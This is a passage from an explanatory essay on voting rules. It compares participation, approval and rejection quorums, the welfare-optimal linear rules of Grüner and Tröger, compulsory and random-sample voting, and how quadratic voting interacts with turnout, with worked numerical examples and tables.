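Maniquet and Morelli compared the two quorums in a model where voting has no cost and nobody knows exactly how many people will be able to vote. Under an approval quorum, people always do best by voting for the option they prefer. Under a participation quorum, two kinds of mistake are possible.

With a participation quorum of 40%, if 35% of people want a change and 20% oppose it, the opponents can block it by staying home, which is the Italian problem. A quorum can also let a change pass when more people oppose it than support it. If 42% want the change and 48% oppose it, the opponents would win by voting, but they may stay home in the hope that turnout will fall below 40%. The change then passes by 42% to nothing. Once the other opponents have decided to abstain, no single opponent can gain by voting, since one vote can't beat the 42% but might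 complete the quorum. Maniquet and Morelli find this mistake most plausible when support for the change is only slightly above the quorum.

Parties respond to quorums too. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models two parties that spend money to bring their supporters to the polls. In the model, support for the reform is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and winning is worth 4 units to either party.

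| Participation quorum | Spending by the status quo party | Spending by the reform party | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In Herrera and Mattozzi's model, a quorum of 40% lowers expected turnout from 50% to 35%, which they call the quorum paradox. A government that wants turnout of at least 40% should set the quorum at about 12%, so that the status quo party gives up campaigning only when turnout would have been below 40% anyway. A quorum of 25% makes the reform more likely to pass, because the status quo party stops competing for votes and the reform party spends more.

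Local property-tax votes in Oregon show how often a quorum can matter. From 1997, these measures needed turnout of at least 50%. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count of 1,117 measures, of which 141 failed only because of the quorum. Half of those 141 would have passed if just enough more people had voted to meet the quorum, even if all of them had voted no.

Herrera and Mattozzi found that their analysis also applies to approval quorums. A party that expects the reform to fall short of an approval quorum has no reason to spend money on mobilising its own supporters. Maniquet and Morelli accept that the difference between approval and participation quorums largely disappears when parties mobilise voters, and base their case for approval quorums on people who decide for themselves whether to vote.

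Voting costs also narrow the difference between approval and participation quorums. Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023), in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, point out that when every opponent stays home, both rules require the same number of yes votes. Under an approval quorum, a no vote matters only if the change gets enough yes votes to meet the quorum. If that is unlikely, opponents have little reason to vote. If the quorum is more than half of the electorate, a no vote can never matter, because too few people remain to outvote a change that meets it. In their calculations, the two quorums produced different results only when voting costs were low and one option was clearly but not overwhelmingly more popular. They suggest that the best choice for welfare is often either an approval quorum of about half of all voters or no quorum.

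Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues tested the rules on 216 students in Heidelberg, in groups of nine. Winning was worth 425 points, and voting cost between 0 and 100 points. Students got 25 points just for voting, to represent civic duty. The table shows how likely supporters of the status quo were to vote.

| Expected supporters of the status quo | No quorum | Participation quorum of 4 | Approval quorum of 3 | Rejection quorum of 4 |
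|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | 66% | 39% | 58% | 63% |
| 5 of 9 | 67% | 40% | 64% | 68% |
| 4 of 9 | 46% | 25% | 43% | 61% |
| 3 of 9 | 31% | 20% | 31% | 43% |

The participation quorum sharply reduced turnout among these students and made the less popular option more likely to win, whichever option that was. The approval quorum had little effect on turnout. In an earlier experiment without the reward for voting, the same researchers found that approval quorums caused boycotts too. An approval quorum may therefore need enough people who vote out of duty to work well.

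Under a rejection quorum, a change fails if enough people vote against it, even if more people vote for it. This suits an intense minority that wants to keep the status quo, because its members have to turn out to win and indifferent people who stay home don't count as opponents. In an experiment, the rejection quorum raised the status quo's chance of winning from 34% to 52% when four people opposed the change and five supported it. Everyone had the same amount at stake, so this made the result worse on average. The quorum would improve results if opponents usually cared more than supporters, but a minority that simply finds voting easier could use the same veto.

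### Why the best rule has no quorum

Grüner and Tröger looked for the best rule when voting is voluntary and takes time and effort, and nobody can make payments. They assumed that each person has the same chance as anyone else of being a strong supporter or a mild opponent of a change, independently of how others feel. They proved that the best rule is linear, meaning that each yes vote and each no vote has a fixed weight, and the change passes if the weighted yes votes exceed the weighted no votes by more than a set amount. Simple majority rule is linear, and so is a two-thirds rule, which gives no votes twice the weight of yes votes.

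In their example, 15 people decide on a reform, and voting costs each of them 1. Each person has a 30% chance of gaining 54 from the reform, a 20% chance of losing 66 and a 50% chance of losing 6. The best rule is to adopt the reform if it gets at least two more yes votes than no votes.

Under this rule, one more vote has about a 15% chance of deciding the result. Voting is therefore worth about 8 to someone who would gain 54 and about 10 to someone who would lose 66, so they vote. It is worth only about 0.9 to someone who would lose 6, so they stay home. If y people vote yes and n vote no, the reform changes the group's welfare by

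54y − 66n − 6(15 − y − n) = 60(y − n) − 90.

This is positive if y − n is above 1.5. A lead of one vote isn't enough, because the abstainers are mild opponents and their small losses add up.

A standard quorum gets some of these cases wrong:

- **Approval quorum of three, with a simple majority.** If two people vote yes and nobody votes no, the reform fails, although it would raise welfare by 30. If three vote yes and two vote no, it passes and lowers welfare by 30.
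- **Participation quorum of four, with a simple majority.** If three people vote yes and nobody votes no, the reform fails, although it would raise welfare by 90. If someone who would lose 66 had also voted no, it would have passed.

Every extra yes vote adds 60 to the welfare gain, and every extra no vote subtracts 60, however many other votes there are. A good rule must therefore trade yes votes against no votes at a constant rate. Under a quorum, that rate changes abruptly when the number of votes reaches the minimum.

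A different rule could also change who votes, so checking each tally isn't enough to prove the general result. Grüner and Tröger therefore compare rules that produce the same turnout. A rule for 15 people must give a result for each of 136 possible tallies, but two numbers, the turnout rates of the two sides, are enough to describe voters' behaviour. Many rules can therefore produce the same turnout, and the best of them is linear.

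They found one exception, which is that a standard quorum can be best if one side abstains completely. Suppose everyone in the group would gain or lose the same amount from the reform, and voting takes very little effort. The group could count only yes votes and adopt the reform if it got eight. All the supporters would vote, and the opponents could stay home because their absence would show that they opposed it. Italy's participation quorum would work like this if every supporter voted. In practice, many supporters also stay home, and the quorum counts them as opponents.

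The required lead in the 15-person example is 10% of the group. Taiwan's yes campaign led by 14% of all eligible voters, so it would have met that requirement. But the right lead depends on what abstainers have at stake, and nobody measured this for Taiwan's 14 million abstainers. If most of them mildly favoured nuclear power, the reform should have needed no lead.

### Compulsory voting and deliberate obstacles

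If all 15 people had to vote, the mild opponents would vote no along with the strong ones. Simple majority rule would then adopt the reform only 5% of the time, although the reform would benefit the group about half the time. The best threshold under compulsory voting is five yes votes out of 15, which makes the decision worth about 41 to the group on average, after subtracting voting costs. Voluntary voting with the two-vote lead is worth about 58, because it distinguishes people who would lose 66 from people who would lose 6 and spares half the group the effort of voting.

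Grüner and Tröger's general result in favour of voluntary voting applies when voting costs are small. The few people who abstain are then almost indifferent, so forcing them to vote makes the group worse off.

The argument is weaker when one known group finds voting harder, as working-class Australians apparently did before voting became compulsory. A fine can correct this without bringing everyone to the polls. Meir points out that a majority is certain to win if the abstention rate is lower than its lead. If A leads by 60% to 40%, it can't lose as long as fewer than 20% of people abstain, whoever they are.

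Compulsory voting can also protect an intense minority that supports the existing policy if the threshold for change reflects how much each side usually cares, as in Drexl and Kleiner's formula. That threshold would be too strict for a large voluntary election, where a supermajority rule also gives opponents of change more reason to vote.

*Efficient Voting with Penalties* (Kwiek, 2017) considers the opposite approach, in which people bear a useless burden to show how much they care. Cardinals electing a pope do something similar when they vote repeatedly until one candidate has two-thirds of the votes, since the more determined side can hold out longer. Kwiek found that such burdens are worthwhile only if people differ enough in how strongly they care. Otherwise, it is better to give each person's vote a fixed weight and impose no penalty. As with the Labour Party's £25 charge, the same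 burden is also harder on some people than on others.

### Choosing voters at random

Meir suggests asking only a few randomly chosen people to vote. Each has a real chance of deciding the result, so they are unlikely to abstain. The table shows what happens when 60% of the population prefers A and everyone in the sample votes.

| People in the sample | Chance that B wins | Chance that one member's vote is decisive |
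|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 48% |
| 15 | 21% | 16% |
| 101 | 2% | 1% |
| 1,001 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

A sample of three picks the less popular option about 35% of the time. Larger samples are much more accurate, but their members have less reason to vote. The members of a sample of 1,001 would probably need payment or a sense of duty for all of them to vote, although paying 1,001 people is much cheaper than getting millions to the polls.

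A random sample has the same strengths and weaknesses as compulsory voting. It gives the right answer when B's supporters simply find voting easier, but the wrong one when they care three times as much as A's supporters. In that second case, a larger sample makes the wrong answer more likely.

Meir also worries that people who know they won't be voting will stop thinking about public affairs. He illustrates this with *Franchise*, a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a computer chooses one man to vote for the whole United States.

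Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2017), in *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates*, proposed a system in which everyone keeps the right to vote:

1. The government selects a random group of citizens, who vote first and receive a payment to cover their voting cost.
2. It publishes the result of this first round.
3. Everyone else decides whether to vote.
4. The option with more votes over both rounds wins.

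Suppose that 55% of five million people prefer A and that 10,000 people vote first. A will lead by about 1,000 votes, give or take about 100. Since no single vote can overcome that lead, nobody else has a reason to vote, and A wins. If voting costs $5, the election costs $50,000 instead of $25 million. The lead that discourages further voting doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, so the first group can be a tiny share of a large country.

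Gersbach and colleagues recognise that this depends on few people voting regardless of their chance of deciding the result. If 1% of the remaining citizens vote out of habit, they add about 50,000 votes in the second round. If 55% of them prefer B, B gains 5,000 votes on A and wins easily.

The model also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If the 45% who prefer B care three times as much as the others, B is the utilitarian choice, but A still leads by about 1,000 votes after the first round. An organised campaign might persuade enough of B's supporters to vote in the second round, but in the model each of them decides alone and stays home.

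Meir and Ghalme suggest a second round for the opposite reason. If the first round of an ordinary election is nearly tied, voters learn that their votes matter more than they thought, and more of them turn out for the second. If one option has a clear lead, it wins without a second round.

### Counting intensity twice

Turnout and quadratic voting can each give more weight to people who care more, so using both may give those people too much. The following calculation is an illustration, not a finding from the literature. It assumes that voting costs are spread evenly between $0 and $5 on both sides, that each vote has the same one-in-1,000 chance of changing the result, that people can buy fractions of a vote and that nobody votes out of duty.

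Suppose 90 people each have an intensity of 1, and 10 people on the other side each have an intensity of 4. The majority has 90 units at stake and the minority has 40, so the majority should win. One unit is worth $1,000, and x quadratic votes cost x squared dollars, in addition to the cost of taking part.

| | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary voting** | | |
| Expected gain from voting | $1 | $4 |
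| Turnout | 20% | 80% |
| Total votes | 18 | 8 |
| **Quadratic voting** | | |
| Votes bought by someone who takes part | ½ | 2 |
| Price of those votes | $0.25 | $4 |
| Expected gain after paying for them | $0.25 | $4 |
| Turnout | 5% | 80% |
| Total votes | 2.25 | 16 |

With ordinary votes, turnout rises in proportion to how much people care, and the majority wins by a ratio of 90 to 40. With quadratic votes, the minority wins by 640 to 90, because intensity counts twice. People who care four times as much buy four times as many votes, as they should, but they also gain 16 times as much from taking part, so their turnout is 16 times as high.

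Someone with intensity v buys pv/2 votes, where p is the chance that one more vote changes the result, and expects to gain p²v²/4 after paying for them. Turnout is therefore proportional to v squared and votes per participant to v, so a group's total votes are proportional to v cubed. As a result, a 10% minority wins if its members care just over twice as much as the majority, although it should win only if they care more than nine times as much.

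If p were higher for the side expected to lose, as in the turnout game, the minority would still win, but by less. The bias disappears if taking part requires no effort. Everyone then buys votes in proportion to their stakes, and the majority wins by 45 to 20. Lalley and Weyl's theorem about quadratic voting avoids the problem because the only burden on voters in their model is the price of the votes. A city using paid quadratic votes could come close to this condition by sending every resident a ballot that takes almost no effort to return.

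A sense of duty also reduces the bias, because it leads people to vote whatever they have at stake. In this example, the majority wins under quadratic voting if at least 36% of each side would vote out of duty and buy votes according to how much they care.
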